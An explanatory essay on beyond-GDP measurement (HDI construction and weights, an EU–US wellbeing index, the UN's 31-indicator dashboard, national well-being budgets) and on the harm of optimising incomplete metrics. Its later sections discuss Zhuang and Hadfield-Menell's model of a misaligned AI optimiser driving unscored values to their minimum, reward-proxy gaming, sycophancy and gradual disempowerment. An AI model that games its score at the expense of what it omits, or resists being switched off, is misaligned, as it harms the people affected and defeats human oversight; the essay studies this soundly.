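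Public trust is even harder to price, and nobody has done it convincingly. A government can save money by breaking a promise to compensate flood victims, and GDP won't fall as a result. The harm comes later, perhaps when officials tell people to evacuate and fewer of them do. The UN group measures social capital by the share of people who say that most people can be trusted. It also adds a fifth kind of capital, institutional capital, which it measures by confidence in the civil service. These surveys can show that trust is falling, but not whether a gain elsewhere, such as a new railway, makes up for the loss.

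### How the Human Development Index works

Capital accounts add up values in money, whereas a composite index converts each measure to a common scale and averages the scores. The best-known example of such an index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which covers health, education and income. The UN Development Programme has published it since 1990.

The first step is scaling. Each measure gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on where it lies between a fixed minimum and maximum:

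score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The limits for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years, so a country with a life expectancy of 72 scores (72 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) = 0.80. The education score averages two such figures, one for the schooling adults have had and one for the schooling children can expect.

The index uses the logarithm of income because an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. With limits of $100 and $75,000, each doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.10, whether a country goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $20,000 to $40,000.

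The second step is to combine the three scores. Until 2010 the HDI used the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. It now uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The geometric mean penalises imbalance. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62. Raising any one score by 0.1 lifts the arithmetic mean to 0.73. The geometric mean rises to 0.69 if the weakest score improves, but only to 0.65 if one of the strong ones does.

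This makes it harder for good scores in two dimensions to hide a bad score in the third, but it doesn't reveal inequality within a dimension. The health score uses a national average, so a country where half the people die at 50 and half at 90 scores the same as one where everyone dies at 70.

### Weights and the trade-offs they hide

The HDI gives its three dimensions equal weight, and small changes in the weights can reorder countries. Suppose country A scores 0.9 for income and 0.5 for health, country B scores 0.6 and 0.75, and both have the same education score. The HDI takes the geometric mean of the three scores, so the two countries tie, but giving health slightly more weight than income would put B ahead.

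| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, weights 50/50 | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| Arithmetic mean, weights 40/60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Geometric mean, weights 50/50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With an arithmetic mean, A leads if income gets more than about 45% of the weight. Few people weigh health against income precisely enough to choose between 45% and 50%, yet newspapers would report one of these countries as the better place to live.

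Analysts have tried several ways of choosing weights. Some use statistical methods that look for patterns in the data, but patterns can't show how much health ought to count, so these methods still involve a value judgement and make it harder to see. Others ask experts or the public, whose answers depend on who is asked and how. A third approach infers weights from people's own preferences, for instance by estimating how strongly health and income are each associated with life satisfaction. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes equal weights as transparent and easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary".

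The economist Martin Ravallion made the best-known criticism of the HDI's trade-offs soon after the switch to the geometric mean. Any index that combines income and life expectancy implies a rate at which one can make up for the other. The UN didn't publish these rates, and Ravallion thought they would surprise most users.

We can work them out from the formula. If schooling stays the same, the HDI stays the same as long as the health score multiplied by the income score does. Suppose life expectancy falls by one year in a poor country and in a rich one:

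| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Life expectancy | 55, falling to 54 | 80, falling to 79 |
| Extra yearly income that keeps the HDI unchanged | $70 | $5,550 |

In dollars, a year of life in the rich country appears to be worth almost 80 times as much. In the poor country, growth of 7% would be enough to hide a decline in the health system that shortened everyone's life by a year. Ravallion also found that the index put an implausibly high value on schooling compared with what schooling adds to earnings. He argued that a different formula could penalise imbalance without producing such results.

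The index's producers replied that it was meant to measure what people are able to do, not to put a price on life, and that it includes income as a rough stand-in for everything besides health and education. The comparison in dollars also exaggerates the difference, since $70 is a lot to someone who lives on $1,000. As a share of income, the rise needed to offset the lost year is 7% in the poor country and 11% in the rich one. The value is still lower in the poor country, but by much less than the 80-fold difference in dollars.

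Mahbub ul Haq, who led the HDI project, defended using a single number on more practical grounds, arguing that only a number as crude as GDP could compete with it. This persuaded Amartya Sen, the economist who helped design the index and had at first thought one number too crude. GDP also hides trade-offs, since it weights goods by their prices and gives no weight to an extra year of life.

The HDI can be better than GDP alone without being a theory of the value of life. But ministers do compare their rankings with those of their neighbours, and a country can rise in the rankings while its people's health gets worse. Publishing the index's implied trade-offs beside the rankings would cost almost nothing.

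### A European index puts Europe ahead

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a more elaborate index in April 2026. *A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic* (Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues, 2026) uses 42 indicators to compare the European Union with the United States. It scales each indicator between the lowest and highest values in a group of mostly rich countries, averages the indicators within each of six components, and takes the geometric mean of the components.

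| Measure, 2010 to 2023 | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | +17% | +25% |
| Index of present well-being (0 to 100) | +9.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Index that also covers inequality, institutions, nature and the future | +4.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Average life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 6.43 to 6.58 | 7.27 to 6.72 |

This comparison depends less on the researchers' weights for the six components than one might expect, because Europe did better than the United States on all six, though only marginally on some. Institutional quality fell in both. With an arithmetic mean, no set of weights on these components could make the American change look better than the European one. The geometric mean also depends on starting levels, but that is unlikely to reverse the result.

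The size of the gap is much less certain. Brosio and Giovannini write that Europe's improvement was nearly eight times larger, which comes from dividing 9.5 by 1.2. If the American gain had been 0.6 points, the ratio would have been nearly sixteen, although the difference would have grown only from 8.3 to 8.9 points. On the broader index, a ratio would not make sense because the American figure fell.

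Scaling can also change the size of the gap. The American suicide rate rose from 13.2 to 15.6 per 100,000 between 2010 and 2021. If suicide is one of ten equally weighted indicators in a 100-point index, and rates in the sample run from 3 to 23, that rise lowers the American score by 1.2 points. If a country with a rate of 43 is added to the sample, the same rise lowers the score by only 0.6 points.

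The choice of indicators also affects the ranking. In the nature component, Europe has lower greenhouse gas emissions per person, uses less material and gets more of its energy from renewables. The United States has more natural land, cleaner air by the measure used, and fewer deaths from extreme weather. An index that used only the last three indicators would put the United States ahead on nature.

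Where a country stands is also a separate question from how it is changing. In 2023 Americans still reported slightly higher life satisfaction than Europeans. The United States was also well ahead on what Benczur and colleagues call resources for the future, which include factories, equipment and education. Its lead there shrank only from 12.6 points to 11.4. Based on these figures, someone who cares mainly about the next generation could prefer the American position.

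The researchers also tried a measure called equivalent income. Suppose someone earns $50,000, can expect to live to 75, and would give up $8,000 a year to live to 80. Her equivalent income is $42,000, less than that of someone who earns $45,000 and can already expect to reach 80. Their version also subtracts an amount for inequality in income and length of life. Adjusting for health removes much of the American lead. Adjusting for income inequality as well reverses it from around 2010, even for readers who dislike inequality only moderately, though perhaps not for those who don't mind it.

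Europe's faster improvement is fairly believable, but the claim that Europeans are now better off is a matter of judgement. The researchers had no obvious way to cheat, though they work mostly for the European Commission, and any index-maker can try several formulas before publishing one.

### The UN's 31 indicators

In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a limited set of indicators to go alongside GDP. The Secretary-General appointed a group of 14 experts, who published their report in May 2026. They chose a dashboard with four components:

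| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights and respect for the planet) | 5 | Deaths in conflict; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income; healthy life expectancy; loneliness; time spent on unpaid care |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%; women's hourly pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of produced capital; environmental assets; trust in other people |

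Many countries already collect the data for nearly half of the indicators, because these come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP left out measures of effort, such as research spending, because it wanted to show how people's lives were going rather than what governments had tried.

The main reason given for a dashboard was that it shows a government where it is doing badly. If schools improve while the air gets worse, a composite index might not change, but a dashboard would show a minister which department to call. The drawback is that it would not show whether the country is better off overall.

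The experts wanted a headline number as well but couldn't agree on one. Their report sketches two. The simpler one adjusts household income for inequality, compared with a fixed international benchmark. There are several ways to do this, and one would be:

adjusted income = average income × (1 − Gini index) ÷ (1 − benchmark Gini index)

The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. With a benchmark of 0.36, a country with an average income of $30,000 and a Gini index of 0.30 gets an adjusted income of about $32,800. A richer but less equal country, with an average income of $34,000 and an index of 0.45, gets about $29,200. The second proposal would also lower a country's adjusted income if it had poor results in areas such as health and the environment. For most of these areas, nobody has yet estimated weights that reflect what people want.

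### Gaps in the dashboard

Many of the dashboard's entries will be blank at first. Only 18% of countries have data on whether people were satisfied with their last experience of public services, and 26% on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. About 44% have environmental accounts. Some of the indicators meant to show how growth affects nature are among the most out of date. The biodiversity figures stop in 2014, and in early 2026 the latest figures for air pollution in cities were from 2019. GDP figures are usually a few months old.

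Some indicators are also weak proxies. At the launch, Pakistan's delegate objected that the dashboard measures peace only by deaths in conflict. A dictatorship that has frightened everyone into silence could score perfectly on that measure. The experts accept that their five indicators of peace, human rights and the environment give a partial view, and say that torture and forced disappearances can't be meaningfully reduced to numbers.

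The dashboard mostly omits costs that fall on other countries. If a country closes its steelworks and imports steel instead, the emissions are counted in the exporting country's figures. The expert group recommends separate indicators for such spillovers but has none to propose yet.

### Governments' responses

Almost every government that spoke at the launch welcomed the idea of looking beyond GDP. They disagree about what the new numbers will be used for, and much of that disagreement is about money.

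International lenders often use national income to decide which countries get cheap loans. This can work badly for a small island with fairly high incomes, where one hurricane may destroy more than a year's output. The Group of 77 and China (2026), which speaks for most developing countries, wants lenders to take the new measures into account when deciding who gets these loans. Canada, Australia and New Zealand told the United Nations that this should not be the measures' main purpose, because other indices already exist for it.

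The dispute also matters for data quality. Governments have a reason to understate their results if good ones could lose them cheap loans, and to overstate them if they want to impress voters. Campbell's law would apply to the dashboard once either pressure became strong.

The small island states, which might gain most from a broader measure, are among the more cautious. In June 2026 their alliance, AOSIS (2026), said the talks should examine the report without endorsing it or turning it into permanent institutions, and that the framework should be voluntary. Several of its members have small statistical offices, and they also don't want new indicators to compete with the vulnerability index they have spent years promoting.

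By September, the talks had received more than 160 written submissions. According to the United Nations (2026), governments and other contributors still disagreed about headline numbers, with some wanting none, some wanting a few and some wanting a single index. Mexico had matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data. The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution.

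### An index or a dashboard

An advantage of a composite index is that people notice it. A newspaper can print a ranking, and a prime minister may have to explain why the country has dropped four places. The designers also have to decide how much each component counts, even if they explain the decision only in a technical appendix. The main danger is that a country can score well overall while something important gets worse, and most readers will never check the components.

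A dashboard keeps bad results visible, but readers can choose which results to look at. For example, *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) shows that GDP per person and the share of energy from low-carbon sources were both up in Britain's figures for autumn 2026. Trust in the government was unchanged at about one person in four. More young people were out of work and education than before, and people rated their own health lower. A minister could quote only the first two results, or an opponent only the last two, without saying anything false.

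It is fairly easy to notice what someone has left out of seven measures, but much harder with 31 or 59, and a busy reader may go back to GDP. It therefore seems sensible to publish both a dashboard and an index, as long as the index comes with its components and with the results under a few other reasonable weights. Readers can then see whether a country's rank holds under all of these weights or depends on a choice they could make for themselves.

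### Whether anyone decides differently

Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari, who work on alternatives to GDP in developing countries and elsewhere, think the hardest part is persuading governments to use these measures in budgets, since national statistical offices can already assemble much of the data. The UN's experts admit that earlier efforts had limited political effect. The Point's *UN takes a step towards ending GDP era* describes a budget speech that Australia's treasurer gave a week after the UN report came out, in which GDP growth was still the main sign of economic health, even though Australia has its own well-being framework.

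The UK has gone furthest in measuring well-being. It publishes 59 well-being indicators a year and updates seven of them every quarter so that they can be reported alongside GDP. It's hard to name a major decision that the quarterly figures have changed. Britain took a more practical step by adding well-being to the Green Book, the Treasury's rules for comparing the costs and benefits of public projects. Guidance from 2021 lets officials put a monetary value on raising one person's life satisfaction by one point, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year. The standard value is £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

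Suppose a £2 million programme for lonely pensioners raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for a year:

benefit = 1,000 × 0.2 × £13,000 = £2.6 million

The programme is worth funding at the standard value of well-being and only just breaks even at the lowest one. Without a monetary value, its main benefit might have been described only in words, beside a cost of £2 million. Putting a value on well-being lets officials include it when they compare projects, although ministers can still ignore the comparison, and the effect on life satisfaction is often a guess.

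In 2019 Jacinda Ardern's government in New Zealand presented its first Wellbeing Budget, in which ministries had to show how their requests would serve a short list of priorities, such as mental health and child poverty. The budget included NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. A 2020 law required governments to state their well-being objectives in the budget and the Treasury to report on the country's well-being at least every four years.

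The spending doesn't prove that the framework changed much, because Ardern's party had promised to spend more on mental health and reduce child poverty before there was a Wellbeing Budget, and might have done so without one. The spending also didn't bring quick results. The Treasury's first well-being report, in 2022, found that young people's mental distress had been getting worse.

The New Zealand government that took office in late 2023 dropped the Wellbeing Budget label and emphasized growth and spending control more. Parliament has also reversed itself on local government. It removed four kinds of well-being from the stated purpose of local councils in 2012, restored them in 2019 under Labour, and received a bill to remove them again in 2025. The UN's experts cite New Zealand's budgets as evidence that well-being measures last once they become part of ordinary government business, but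 these reversals suggest that the measures can depend heavily on who wins the election. New Zealand still collects the data. It told the UN in May 2026 that its broader measures inform officials' long-term advice to ministers, a more modest role than shaping each budget.

In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 sets seven national goals and requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created an independent commissioner to speak for people not yet born. Supporters of the Act often point to the M4 relief road, a planned motorway around Newport expected to cost well over £1 billion. The commissioner opposed it, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it against the advice of a planning inspector.

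The Act probably helped, because it gave opponents of the road an official argument and a public official to make it, but Wales might have reached the same decision without the law. The government's own lawyers had argued at the public inquiry that the road was compatible with the Act. Drakeford said that the cost was reason enough to refuse the road, and that he would have refused it whatever the cost because of the damage to the environment.

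Evaluations of the Act have been lukewarm. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies could give good examples of working differently but were not doing so consistently. In 2025 he concluded that the Act was still not driving the system-wide change it was intended to bring. Short-term funding was part of the problem, since a health board that learns its budget a year at a time will struggle to spend money now on preventing illness in 2040. The Act is also hard to enforce. The commissioner can make recommendations but can't overrule anyone, and in 2019 a High Court judge rejected an attempt to use the Act to challenge a school closure.

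## A model of partial optimisation, and rules for choosing metrics

No list of indicators covers everything people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when optimising hard for an incomplete list does more harm than good. The paper is about AI systems, but the model applies equally well to a school or a hospital.

### Optimising part of what matters

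In the model, the world has several attributes that people want more of, but these compete for limited resources. An optimiser, such as an AI system or a head teacher, is scored on only some of these attributes. It keeps changing things until the score is as high as possible.

Suppose a school divides 100 hours of teaching between tested and untested subjects, and the true value of the education is:

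value = √(tested hours) + √(untested hours)

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a subject adds less than the one before. The score counts only tested hours, and the school starts with 36 of them.

| Tested hours (the score) | Untested hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 81 | 19 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Raising the score helps a little at first. Past 50 hours it does harm, and past 64 the pupils are worse off than when the school started. Most of the harm comes from moving the last 19 hours.

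Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, everything the score leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If the school still spent an hour on an untested subject, it could raise the score by moving that hour to a tested one, so it would not yet have reached a final state.

That might not matter if the omitted things were worth little. Their main result gives conditions under which the damage has no limit:

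- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, the achievable states above any given level of value form a compact set, which means one that is closed and bounded. Diminishing returns like those in the school help to make this true.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising a fixed, incomplete score eventually pushes true value down to any given level, however low, whichever attributes the score includes and whatever route the optimiser takes.

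Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. A chronological feed might start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, worth 16. The company scores only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. As those two rise, the feed might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible, worth 20. If the omitted attributes can't go below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, worth 14.1. In the researchers' simulation, the feed eventually lost value whichever two attributes the company scored.

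### When the result applies

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts that the omitted attributes end up at their minimum, but thinks compactness is the wrong test of whether this does harm.

Compactness doesn't guarantee harm, because the result depends heavily on how far the omitted things can fall. A badly run school might get 16 useful hours from tested subjects and 25 from untested ones, and lose the other 59 to disorder. Its true value is 4 + 5 = 9. A new head who cares only about test scores will eventually get 100 useful hours from tested subjects, which is worth 10, so the pupils end up slightly better off. Crude targets may therefore do more good in failing organisations than in decent ones.

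Compactness also rules out any case with a limit to how bad things can get. The school is such a case, because teaching hours can't go below zero, yet the score still does harm there.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if something the score omits is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that thing at its minimum is worse than today's. The first school meets the condition because it starts at 14 and can't do better than 10 without untested subjects. The badly run school, which starts at 9, doesn't meet it. A manager could apply this test without mathematics by asking whether excellent results on the metric would make up for losing an omitted thing entirely.

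Neither version gives a timescale for the harm. If the first school moved one hour a year, it would take 28 years to get back to where it started, and the head who chose the score would have retired with an excellent record before the school was any worse off.

### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the optimiser has to leave everything outside the score unchanged. The badly run school could then turn its 59 lost hours into tested ones while keeping its 25 untested hours, which would raise its value from 9 to 13.7. The first school has no spare hours, so it couldn't change anything. In practice, it is hard to hold things constant when nobody is measuring them.

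Another remedy is to update the score at regular intervals. Each time, people check what matters most at that point relative to the resources it uses, and put that into the score. In the first school, an extra tested hour initially adds about 0.083 and losing an untested hour subtracts about 0.063, so the move is worthwhile. At 50 hours each, the two are equal and the head should stop. Updating the score works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can react. An optimiser that might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny rise in the score is safe only if people switch it off immediately.

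In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state. Neth objects that people would need to know how much every attribute matters at every step, and they are using a proxy because they don't know this. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to get. At Pandora, most of the lost listening appeared long after a normal test would have ended.

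### When a weak incentive is best

Unlike the optimiser in the model, most employees will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that an employer who can measure only part of the work may do best to pay a fixed wage and rely on this willingness.

Suppose a builder is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee. The homeowner can see whether he is on schedule but can't see how careful he is, and a careless job is worthless. The value of a week's work might be:

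value = £100 × √(hours spent on care × hours spent on keeping to schedule)

With a fixed fee, the builder doesn't mind how he divides his time, so the homeowner can ask for 20 hours on the schedule and 20 on care, and get work worth £2,000. If she adds a bonus for finishing early, he spends all his time on the schedule, because an hour of care is just as tiring but earns him nothing extra. Even if the bonus gets him to work 50 hours, the result is worth nothing. Punishing speed would be no better, because he would then ignore the schedule. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the homeowner can measure punctuality well.

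The proof needs strong assumptions: that only total hours tire the builder, that he will do some work without a bonus, and that the unmeasured part is essential. Few real builders would abandon all care for an extra £1. When tasks compete less directly, and the measure of the first task is accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula comes down to:

best bonus = value of an extra measured hour − (value of an unmeasured hour × unmeasured hours lost)

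Suppose an hour spent on basic skills is worth £10 and an hour spent on critical thinking is worth £20. If each extra hour on basic skills takes 0.3 hours from critical thinking, the best bonus is £10 − £6 = £4. If it takes 0.5 hours, the best bonus is zero. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, the bonus should be more than £10.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned branches of the same chains typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason not to run it down. A manager on a large sales bonus might skip cleaning and repairs. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

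The same theory implies that it is better to separate the tasks where possible. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus for results, while another teaches critical thinking on a fixed salary. The bonus then no longer draws effort away from critical thinking, although the second teacher gets no bonus for teaching it well.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes what strong incentives did at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The bank measured its branch managers' sales every day, and some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and suffered even greater damage to its reputation. Holmström advises employers who want better quality either to reward it or to weaken the rewards for whatever competes with it.

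*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system's reward to writing a contract, since both turn a broad intention into something enforceable. The fixed wage is hard to adapt to AI systems because it relies on people's willingness to do decent work without being rewarded for it, and a system that acts only to raise its score has no such willingness.

### Rules for choosing metrics

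Most organisations can't give up measuring. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system will affect most. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) adds ways to make measures harder to exploit and warns that each has drawbacks. The table covers their main suggestions, along with guardrails.

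| Rule | What it can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use several metrics | Gives omitted things some weight | People don't know which to put first, and can excuse a bad result with a good one |
| Set guardrails | Stops a gain that does known harm | Blocks some harmless changes, and teams may use up whatever harm the limit allows |
| Collect qualitative reports | Reveals problems nobody thought to count | Takes time, and the people who write in may be unusual |
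| Ask the people affected | Reveals costs that fall outside the organisation | They may disagree, and managers can blame the consultation for a bad decision |
| Change or withhold measures | Makes gaming less rewarding | Seems unfair, and makes it harder to compare years |
| Cap the reward | Reduces the pressure to go to extremes | Encourages gaming near the cap and no effort beyond it |

Extra metrics can help even when they are inaccurate. Suppose the first school finds a rough measure of its untested subjects that gives them half their proper weight. A head who maximises the combined score will spend 80 hours on tested subjects and 20 on untested ones. The result is worth 13.4, compared with 10 without the rough measure and a best possible value of 14.1. But this assumes that nobody can fake the new measure. Manheim notes that testing pupils in more subjects achieves little if they can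 cheat in all of them.

Thomas and Uminsky cite Clifford Chance, a law firm that based bonuses on seven criteria, including mentoring, integrity and quality of work, instead of on billable hours alone. Seven criteria are harder to game than one, but they also make it harder for a lawyer to know what the firm wants from her, and for the firm to explain why her bonus went down. National statisticians face a similar problem when they choose between a dashboard and an index.

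Withholding a measure works best when people understand the goal, as with an exam whose syllabus is public but whose questions are secret. Secrets tend to leak or become easy to guess, so Manheim suggests changing the measure after each use. Another option is to choose the measure at random. If faking one measure would earn a manager £1,000, but the firm bases pay on one of five measures picked at random at the end of the year, faking it earns only £200 on average. However, the average reward for honest work on that measure also falls to a fifth.

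Manheim and Holmström disagree about caps. Manheim thinks salespeople with a fixed target are less likely to pester customers than those who earn more for every sale. Holmström points out that salespeople who have already hit the target, or have no hope of reaching it, may hold sales back until next month, whereas a steady commission pays the same for every sale. Both are probably right, but about different kinds of harm. A cap helps when the harm comes from extremes, as in the first school, even if the cap is far too generous, since stopping at 81 hours avoids most of the loss. But when the danger is that people will move results around, a cap gives them a reason to do it, as the eight-minute target did for English ambulance services.

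Manheim also recommends trying to cheat a proposed measure before adopting it, and setting a date to review it. But a school that adds a rule for every trick it can think of may leave its teachers no room for judgement. Manheim would do without a measure that distorts the work more than it improves it, but accepts that managers often neglect what they don't measure.

### A launch decision

Guardrails need exact rules, because a team that is pleased with its main result will find reasons to overlook a vague one. Suppose a language-learning app wants to send people more reminders. Before testing the change, the company writes down four conditions:

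- The number of lessons people complete must rise.
- The share of users who delete the app must not rise by more than 0.5 percentage points.
- Average scores on a test taken without the app's hints must not fall by more than 1 point out of 100.
- After launch, 5% of users will keep the old version. If their average test score is more than 1 point higher after six months, the company will undo the change.

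For the two guardrails, the whole margin of error has to stay within the limit. These are the results after two weeks:

| Measure | Change (margin of error) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons completed | +4% (+2.5 to +5.5) | Pass |
| Users who deleted the app | +0.1 points (−0.1 to +0.3) | Pass |
| Test score, 1,000 people tested per group | −0.5 points (−2.3 to +1.3) | Don't launch yet |
| Test score, 8,000 people tested per group | −0.3 points (−0.9 to +0.3) | Pass |

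The third result was compatible with a loss of more than two points, so the company tested more people. A manager in a hurry might have described it as "no significant fall" and launched. With more people tested, the change passed, and the company launched it. Six months later, users on the old version scored 1.4 points higher, with a margin of 0.8 to 2.0, and the company undid the change. Perhaps the reminders got people to rush through easy lessons, and the loss took months to build up.

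This caution blocks many harmless changes when samples are small. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20, a change with no effect on learning would fail the test-score guardrail about four times in five with 1,000 people per group, and one time in nine with 8,000. Adding guardrails also causes more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of blocking a harmless change, twenty independent ones will block 64% of harmless changes. A company that can't get large samples may do better with two or three guardrails that it takes seriously.

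People can also treat a limit as an allowance. Manheim cites the claim that after regulators capped the hours an airline crew could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Similarly, five changes to the app that each lower test scores by 0.3 points would together lower them by 1.5 points, though no single change would break the rule. To detect the combined drop, the company would have to withhold all five changes from one group of users.

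The company should also name a person who can block the launch. If one team is responsible for lessons and another for test scores, each may expect the other to object. OpenAI's promise to let a model's bad behaviour block a launch, for example, will work only if a particular person is willing to block one. The company should also name someone to run the check six months later, because the team that made the change may be working on something else by then.

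A delayed check is useful only if the company can undo the harm. Learners can go back to the old reminders, but the eye patients in Bristol could not regain their sight. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes that an AI system should not act on an objective until the time period, the people affected and any irreversible losses are explicit. Chang has not tested the proposal, but identifying irreversible losses would help a company decide which harms it must rule out before launch and which it can safely check for later.

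### Stronger AI and better measurement

A head teacher who can move only 14 hours to tested subjects brings the first school to its best possible state, while a more capable one who can move all 64 does the most damage. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued in 2019 that more powerful AI will widen the gap between what we measure and what matters. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument about "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence over society's institutions.

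Neth gives two reasons to expect proxies to do more harm as AI spreads. Developers optimise AI systems heavily during training, which makes a proxy more likely to stop tracking its goal. And one system may serve people worldwide, so a single bad proxy can affect far more of them than a bad manager could.

Chang argues that getting better at pursuing a goal gives a system no reason to question the goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily notice and avoid the side effects. Chang adds that problems such as sycophancy have persisted while models became much more capable. This seems right but incomplete. Sycophantic answers became less common at OpenAI once the company measured them and trained against them, so the problem was partly a lack of measurement.

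AI could supply some of what is missing. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions have relied on numbers because only people could write and interpret detailed accounts of what something means to those involved, and there were never enough people to do this on a large scale. Language models can now do part of this work. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 letters from patients in a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. A model could sort them in an afternoon and pass on the 40 that mention failing eyesight after a cancelled appointment, even if nobody had thought to count such cases.

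This is still a proposal. Kommers and colleagues accept that it will be hard to preserve context and leave room for conflicting interpretations. The larger danger is that the readings become targets themselves. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-marking software, used in at least 22 American states, that gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. If a hospital's funding depended on the tone of patients' letters, the hospital would soon find ways to get positive ones. It would be safer to use the letters as a warning that prompts an investigation, with no reward attached.

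The gap therefore widens if optimisation improves faster than measurement. Companies have a stronger incentive to improve optimisation. A platform earns money from extra clicks the same day, while most of the benefit of finding out what harm those clicks do goes to its users. Without pressure from regulators or large customers, measurement will probably lag behind.
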